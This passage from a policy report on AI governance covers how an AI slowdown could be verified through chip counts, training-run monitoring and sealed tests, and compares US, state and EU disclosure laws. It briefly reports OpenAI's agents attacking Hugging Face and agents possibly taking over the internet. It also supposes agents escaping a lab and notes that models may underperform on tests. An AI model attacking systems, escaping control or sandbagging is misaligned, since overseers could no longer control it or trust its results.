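Coe and Vaynman prove that if giving inspectors access revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat and even if inspection were imperfect.

### Missiles, palaces and battleships

The United States and the Soviet Union solved this problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. Satellites could not reliably track these missiles because their launchers moved. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. In the second round, it proposed inspecting a single production site, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile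 leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The technology had improved, and Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

No such solution emerged in Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. To confirm this, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons and also protected him. The United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits almost only at sites of this kind, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

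Another explanation is that Saddam wanted his enemies to stay unsure of his strength. Coe and Vaynman cite a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence that he was trying to deter Iran in this way. The distinction matters when designing inspections, because a state that is protecting other secrets might accept a narrower kind, while one that wants to preserve doubt will refuse them all.

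Sometimes inspectors are unnecessary. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military models.

### What each check could show about AI

A data centre under construction resembles a battleship, but a finished one is more like an aircraft factory, because the same chips can serve customers or train a new model. States also want to keep the civilian benefits of technologies with military uses, a dilemma that Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine. Four kinds of check could help to verify a slowdown:

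| Check | What it could prove | What rivals could learn | Time to detect a breach | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much computing power a side has | Total capacity and where it is | Months for a new site; never for misuse of declared chips | Rough outside estimates; no agreed inspections |
| Monitoring training runs | That declared chips are not training a model above an agreed size | Size and timing of runs, and perhaps methods | Days or weeks | Research and prototypes |
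| Auditing internal use | Whether a developer is keeping to limits on its own research | The published verdict, plus any leaks | Days with resident auditors; months with periodic visits | In use at Anthropic; no international version |
| Sealed tests | Whether one model is above or below a threshold | Little beyond the answer | Days after a developer submits the model | Experimental |

Observers can do some of the chip counting without permission. A site with 100,000 leading AI chips needs more than 100 megawatts of power, so it is hard to conceal from satellites, though many small sites would be easier to hide. Soviet and American talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks later succeeded, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellite surveillance. Counting chips reveals little that rivals cannot already estimate, but the count is weak evidence of restraint.

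To monitor training, chips could regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model being trained. The developer would later hand over the data and code for a random sample of these records, and inspectors would rerun those parts of the training on a computer that both sides trusted. If 2% of the records were false, checking 100 of them would expose the fraud 87% of the time. But inspectors who rerun the work would see some of the developer's methods. Chips can also give slightly different results for the same calculation, so an honest developer might fail the check. Coe and Vaynman's main model has no false alarms, and they accept that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain.

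Neither method would reliably detect a laboratory that was using AI to automate its research through many small experiments. Someone would have to check for that inside the laboratory. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that outsiders can do this within about three months, though rivals also learned from it roughly how fast the company was moving. An auditor checking only restraint could publish just whether the company had stayed within an agreed pace.

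Rivals would still have to trust the auditor, even though a neutral organisation that reports only whether each side is complying removes, in principle, the conflict between transparency and security. Each side may fear that the organisation is biased or that the other side's spies have infiltrated it, as happened in Iraq. China, for example, would find it hard to accept an American nonprofit.

Sealed tests are closest to the missile sensor. The developer puts its model, and the evaluator puts its secret questions, into a computer that neither can open and that outputs only a pass or fail. The evaluator must also limit the number of tests, because if it could change the pass mark each time, seven results would locate a score between 0 and 100 to within one point. A sealed test cannot show that the developer submitted its best model, or that the model performed as well as it could.

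A slowdown would therefore need several checks at once, and each would have to take less time than the longest delay the competitors could tolerate. The hardware methods do not yet meet this standard. IFP recommends that the American government and industry form a consortium to build prototypes, set up test sites, run prize competitions and construct a "fully verifiable data center". It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without consent.

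### Paying a laggard in knowledge

Verification alone gives a laggard no reason to accept a deal that leaves it behind. Stafford and Trager (2022) propose in *The IAEA Solution* that the leader share knowledge with the laggard in exchange for its agreement. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology.

In one model, two states can do research in each period. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that hurts both. At some unknown point, one more discovery will give its maker a decisive technology. The states can strike a bargain in which only the leader does research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. It keeps the decisive discovery for itself. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts its own research, they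 go back to racing.

The leader is then sure to finish first, and the laggard gets technology that somebody else has paid for and tested. Both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. Money would not work as well, because a leader that got far enough ahead would have no reason to go on paying, and the laggard, foreseeing this, would refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to threaten to race again.

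When the decisive technology is very valuable, the bargain may work only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard only one discovery behind would rather try to overtake, and the leader would rather stop sharing if the gap is three or more.

According to *The IAEA Solution*, neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly. The leader could hide some discoveries, but it usually couldn't sell products based on them, and the laggard has already accepted that the leader will finish first. The laggard could do some secret research, but a project large enough to threaten the leader would require hiring and purchases that are hard to hide. A little undetected cheating may even help by making the deal more attractive to the laggard.

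These arguments are weaker for AI because developers can use hidden models in their own research and so need fewer new staff. A secret project's computing power may then be its only visible sign.

The nuclear precedent is encouraging but ambiguous. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, but allies' promises of protection also contributed to this restraint. Some critics think civilian nuclear aid spread weapons technology. A leader in AI would face the same worry about anything it shared.

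### The calls for pacing

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,300 people eventually signed it, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* explained that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. It asked only for the means to slow down, although ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described it as a request to do so.

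IFP objected that "pacing" was vague and that the statement gave no specific justification for its claims. The vagueness is a practical problem because inspectors cannot check an undefined limit. IFP suggested thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety work or new uses for existing AI. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

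Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow down because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, as some bank supervisors have.
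2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company had begun working with such evaluators by November. The paper also proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still opposed a complete pause.

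*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the September proposal within a day. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier. Such endorsements are nonbinding, and rivals cannot verify them until evaluators start work.

Other critics distrusted the source of the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. The worry about protecting incumbents is that if everyone has to advance at the same speed, the company in front stays in front. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is unlikely to reassure a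 company that is behind.

Anthropic's interest in the outcome does not make the risks less real, and the company's first step exposes its own work before anyone else's. But the objection is right that the plan has a gap. In Stafford and Trager's account, the laggard gets a steady supply of technology in return for staying behind. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while negotiating with China, so China would mainly gain a smaller risk of disaster.

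### What the United States and China have agreed

After President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that China and the United States had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments have not published any method of verification.

The United States and China put more in writing when President Xi visited Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical. In them, the two countries establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, schedule its next exchange for November at the latest, and promise a communication channel for AI incidents. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set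 up AI safety channel*, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese text uses "AI".

The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, the United States could explain that it had not ordered the attack. The message would not be evidence of this, so China would have to decide whether to believe it.

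The results of the November meeting in Shenzhen are less certain, because most of what is known comes from officials' remarks:

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The two countries need some "joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks, without details |
| AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| Humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a television interview the next day |

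Catherine Thorbecke reports the first two in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), and AsiaOne reports the third in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). At the summit, Trump spoke against global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

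*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how this promise will work. It would be among the hardest promises to verify, because satellite images cannot show whether a person or a program chose a target, and an inspector would need access to the other side's military command systems to check.

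## Designing disclosure rules for AI developers

A government needs another country's consent to inspect AI projects there, but it can order developers on its own territory to report on theirs. The wording of the order affects the race, because a report that helps officials prepare for a danger may also show competitors who is ahead.

### Five choices

Whoever writes a disclosure rule has to decide what developers report, who receives it, how soon, in how much detail, and whether developers have a choice. The models bear on all five, though seldom strongly enough to settle the matter:

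| Choice | What the models suggest | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | Public news of capability can raise or lower the risk, while news of restraint helps rivals to slow down | Weakly for capability, because nobody has measured enmity or the capability range; better for restraint, if false alarms are rare |
| To whom | Telling defenders but not rivals avoids pursuit | Fairly strongly, as long as the channel rarely leaks |
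| How soon | Rivals must learn quickly that someone has broken an agreement | Strongly on the direction, but not on the number of weeks |
| In what detail | A rating gives away less than a score | Weakly; finer feedback made no detectable difference to total bids in Goel and colleagues' experiment |
| Compulsory or not | Firms left to themselves hide their strength, and advanced laboratories hide more dangerous findings | Fairly strongly, because two quite different models agree |

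Disclosure rules should set different deadlines for different kinds of information. News that a developer is showing restraint is useful only while it is recent, but news of its capabilities is less likely to provoke a rival once it is old. A rule could give developers a few days to announce that they have stopped or resumed a large training run, and a year to publish what their unreleased models can do.

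In Ding's numerical example, forcing every laboratory to publish its dangerous findings makes an accident more likely, because the rival always speeds up. Ding does not analyze a rule requiring confidential reports, but its effect can be calculated from the same figures. A fifth of laboratories have a dangerous finding, and each confidential report lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points. If all of these laboratories reported confidentially and nothing leaked, the overall risk would fall by 0.4 points, compared with 0.16 when laboratories choose whether and how to report.

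After a leak, the rival would speed up, adding 4 points. In this example, the compulsory rule would therefore achieve nothing if half the reports leaked, but it would still beat the voluntary system if fewer than about 30% did.

A bigger worry is that a developer that must report every danger it finds may stop looking for them. Ding raises this possibility, citing a 2026 model by Friehe and Schulte of how disclosure rules affect product testing. In the example, the compulsory rule would lose its advantage if it led laboratories to miss more than about 60% of the dangers they would otherwise have found. A rule that requires reporting should therefore require testing too.

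### What the law requires

By late 2026 California and the European Union had disclosure laws in force for the most advanced models, and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The United States had no federal statute.

| Law | What developers publish | What only authorities receive | What developers may leave out of publications | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each released model | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks of internal use | Trade secrets, and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Covered by the framework and the confidential summaries |
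| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and model reports | Incident reports | Much of the text follows California's | Covers models developed in the state |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where these help to limit risk | Full safety framework, model reports and incident reports | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards | Mostly outside the rules until release |
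| Federal policy | Nothing compulsory | Nothing compulsory | Not applicable | Voluntary testing before release |

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they define dangerous capabilities, test for them and respond to them. A developer that writes a vague framework therefore commits itself to little. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

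Each time such a developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines release as making the model available to a third party, excluding sharing mainly for development or testing, so a developer need not publish a report on a model it keeps for itself. Instead, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, by default every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses. The office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center runs the portal that receives these summaries.

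Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a rival could steal even the most advanced model without triggering a report. The EU's code of practice gives developers five days to report such a theft, whether or not anyone is hurt.

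A Californian developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives others more reason to believe a developer's safety claims. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company big enough to face the heaviest duties.

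California may soon ask more of AI developers. OpenAI had opposed the state's SB 53, but asked for the law to be strengthened after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

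New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that differed from California's, but the governor negotiated amendments, which she signed in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments replaced much of the text with California's and adopted its definition of the models covered (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and may accept a federal standard for incident reporting in place of the state's, according to the law firm Davis Polk. California's law contains a similar option.

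The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign it send the AI Office a detailed report on each model by the time of release and report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

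The European duties apply to models on the EU market. They mostly do not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research, even if it is the company's most capable. The Commission may still learn about a model before release, because the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the computing threshold.

Under US federal policy, developers can voluntarily give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The executive order that established this arrangement expressly avoids creating a licensing requirement (Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the wording). Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the government has classified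 the standards for testing these models. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to learn what officials are looking for, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether a pass means much.

On 29 September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists its main promises as internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. If the auditors report only to the board, regulators and rivals will learn nothing from them.

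Two draft bills in Congress would replace some of the state rules. A House draft would make large developers disclose catastrophic risks but bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A Senate draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse, with Trump opposed to legislation. If a federal law overrode SB 53 without replacing its summaries of internal use, officials would lose their only regular, compulsory source of information about unreleased models.

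### One dangerous model under three rules

Suppose that on 1 March laboratory A's tests show that an unreleased model can help an amateur make a known biological weapon, which passes A's own danger threshold. A rival, laboratory B, has no such model. The table follows the news under three possible rules:

| | Public report within 15 days | Confidential report within 15 days | Confidential report, then an anonymous yearly count |
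|---|---|---|---|
| The public learns | That A has the model, and what A is doing about it | Nothing | Ten months later, that some developer had such a model |
| The regulator learns | What the public learns, and more if it can demand the redacted parts | The full test results | The full test results |
| B learns | That A is ahead, and that this danger is real | Nothing, unless there is a leak | Ten months later, how many other developers reported one |

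The public report gives B a reason to hurry, but also a reason to test its own models for the same danger. Redactions can hide how A got its model to produce the instructions, but B still learns that A has a model good enough to produce them, which is the fact that matters most to a competitor.

A confidential report lets the regulator alert biosecurity officials and ask A to keep the model locked down. But B may be a few months from building a model just as dangerous, and the regulator cannot warn B without revealing some information. If the regulator quietly asks every developer to run the same new test, B will guess that somebody has found something. B won't know who, which may be enough to prevent a panic if there are several plausible candidates.

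How well a yearly count protects A depends on how many developers it covers. Suppose it covers six, and B thinks each of the other five has a 30% chance of having such a model. If the count is two and B has no such model itself, B's estimate for A rises to 40%. If B believes that only A and one other developer are capable of building one, B can conclude from the same count that A has one.

The delay protects A as well. A finding made at a random time of the year appears in the count six months later on average, and by then a laboratory three months behind may have reached the same point by itself. The delay also makes the count useless as a warning, but legislators and researchers can use it to see whether dangerous findings are becoming more common.

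SB 53 would handle A's discovery differently from all three. The 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents wouldn't apply, because nobody has been hurt. A would include the finding in its next summary of internal risks, perhaps three months later. From 2027 the state will also produce anonymized yearly reports on incidents and on warnings from safety staff, but A's model could appear in them only if one of those staff had reported it. The public would find out if A released the model, but otherwise might never know.

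The summary might also go no further than the office that receives it. The law expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. It doesn't expressly allow this for summaries of internal use, and it requires the office to restrict them to staff who need to know. A confidential report makes an accident less likely only if it reaches someone who can act on it, which for a biological danger probably means federal agencies and the companies that make synthetic DNA.

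### Passing reports to the people who can act

O'Brien and colleagues (2024) proposed coordinated disclosure, a practice borrowed from software security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the program's maker privately and publishes the details after the maker has had time to fix it. Developers and outside evaluators who find signs of a dangerous capability would report them to a central coordinator, which would pass each report to the agencies and companies best placed to respond. Some reporting routes could be compulsory and others voluntary.

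The coordinator's main job in this system is to deliver reports, whereas the recipient in California's system mainly receives them. The coordinator can also compare reports. One evaluator's odd result may mean little, but similar results from three laboratories suggest that the whole field is about to acquire an ability.

Fixed publication deadlines work well for software flaws because a flaw is no longer dangerous once it is repaired. But no equivalent repair exists for AI models' ability to design pathogens, and the danger grows as more developers catch up. A sensible period of secrecy would therefore end when comparable models become widely available. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best public ones, so defenders may have little time to prepare.

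### What governments should tell each other

A national regulator that receives such a report must also decide whether to tell its foreign counterparts. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for their governments, should share with a network of similar bodies in other countries. The proposal asks whether a piece of information contains companies' secrets, and whether a leak could advance dangerous capabilities or harm national security:

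| Share by default | Decide case by case | Do not share by default |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for testing and managing risk | Early research results | Test results before a model's release |
| Testing software | Detailed testing methods | Access to unreleased models |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Forecasts of capabilities and risks | Reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |
| Lessons about running an institute | Test results after a model's release | Model weights and companies' research secrets |

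Institutes could still share items in the last column with a trusted ally. One reason for caution is that the institutes depended on companies' goodwill for access to models, and a company might stop cooperating if it saw its results reach foreign competitors. Thurnherr accepts that this argument would be weaker if governments could compel companies to hand over information, as the EU and California now can to some extent.

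Each extra recipient of disclosed information makes a leak more likely. Even a test result alone can help a competitor, because it may point to a line of research that the competitor had not thought promising.

The ranking fits the race models fairly well, since it allows free sharing of methods but restricts fresh evidence of who is ahead. But the network would receive the least information before a dangerous model's release, which is when a country whose hospitals or power grid are at risk would most like to know about it. An institute could narrow the gap by sending a warning that describes the threat and the defence but leaves out the model's name, the developer and the scores.

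### The case against secrecy

All these arrangements require the public to trust people it cannot watch. Citizens would suffer from a disaster, but they cannot punish a careless developer or an inattentive regulator if the evidence is confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-risk summaries and employees' reports from the state's public records law, and only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties.

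Coverage of the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face shows the value of publicity. According to Duball, The New York Times obtained company emails and reported that staff had raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models months earlier and had been ignored. Voters and customers had an obvious interest in knowing that, while rivals had little to gain because it would not help them build a better model.

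Secrecy also removes independent checks. METR found weak evidence and a miscounted survey answer when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. It could do this because the company let outsiders read and criticise its reasoning. An official with a three-page summary and no specialist staff would probably have missed both problems. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they use outside evaluators, but they can choose not to use any.

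Another risk is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The industry has already shaped the rules. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53, and MultiState notes that New York's final law lost its provisions on outside audits and whistleblowers. Regulators, companies and critics also hire from the same small group of experts. Among the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one now works for Anthropic, one for OpenAI and one for the California office that receives the reports. None of this proves that anyone has acted improperly, but a public record would make it easier to tell whether anyone has.

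Finally, a confidential system stores every developer's secrets in one place, so a spy who got into the regulator's files could compare all the leading laboratories at once. This would be worse than either openness or secrecy, because the most aggressive rival would know who was ahead while the public and the more scrupulous competitors did not.

Defenders of confidentiality can answer much of this criticism by limiting what they keep secret. A regulator can publish whether each developer followed its own framework, how many reports it received, how long officials took to respond and what they ordered, without revealing what any model can do. It can also keep less sensitive information in its own files by reading the most sensitive results at the developer's offices and recording only a judgement. Secrecy can also have a time limit. California already requires developers to keep unredacted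 documents for five years, and a small amendment could require them to publish those documents at the end of that period.

Outside auditors can supply some of the missing expertise. In 2026 California passed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that create a state-recognised system of AI audits. The governor's office called them the country's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) instead counts California as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia. Auditors have reason to be lenient when developers choose and pay them. As a check, Ding suggests comparing developers' public warnings with compulsory confidential logs of all their test results. A regulator or evaluator could then see which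 dangers a company had decided not to mention.

Employees are another safeguard, since they may know about a problem that neither auditors nor officials have noticed. SB 53 gives special protection only to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed this protection. "Illusion" is a little strong, because the law preserves other employees' existing right to report violations. But an engineer outside the safety team who sees something dangerous but legal has much less protection, and extending the special protection to all staff would reveal nothing to rivals.

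Regulatory capture is the hardest objection to answer, because adding recipients to guard against it also makes leaks more likely. In the example based on Ding's figures, a compulsory confidential rule could withstand many leaks, which suggests erring towards more recipients, such as a legislative committee as well as an agency. Neither the regulator nor the developer should have the power to extend a file's secrecy, since both would be embarrassed if it became public that the developer had created a danger and the regulator had overlooked it.
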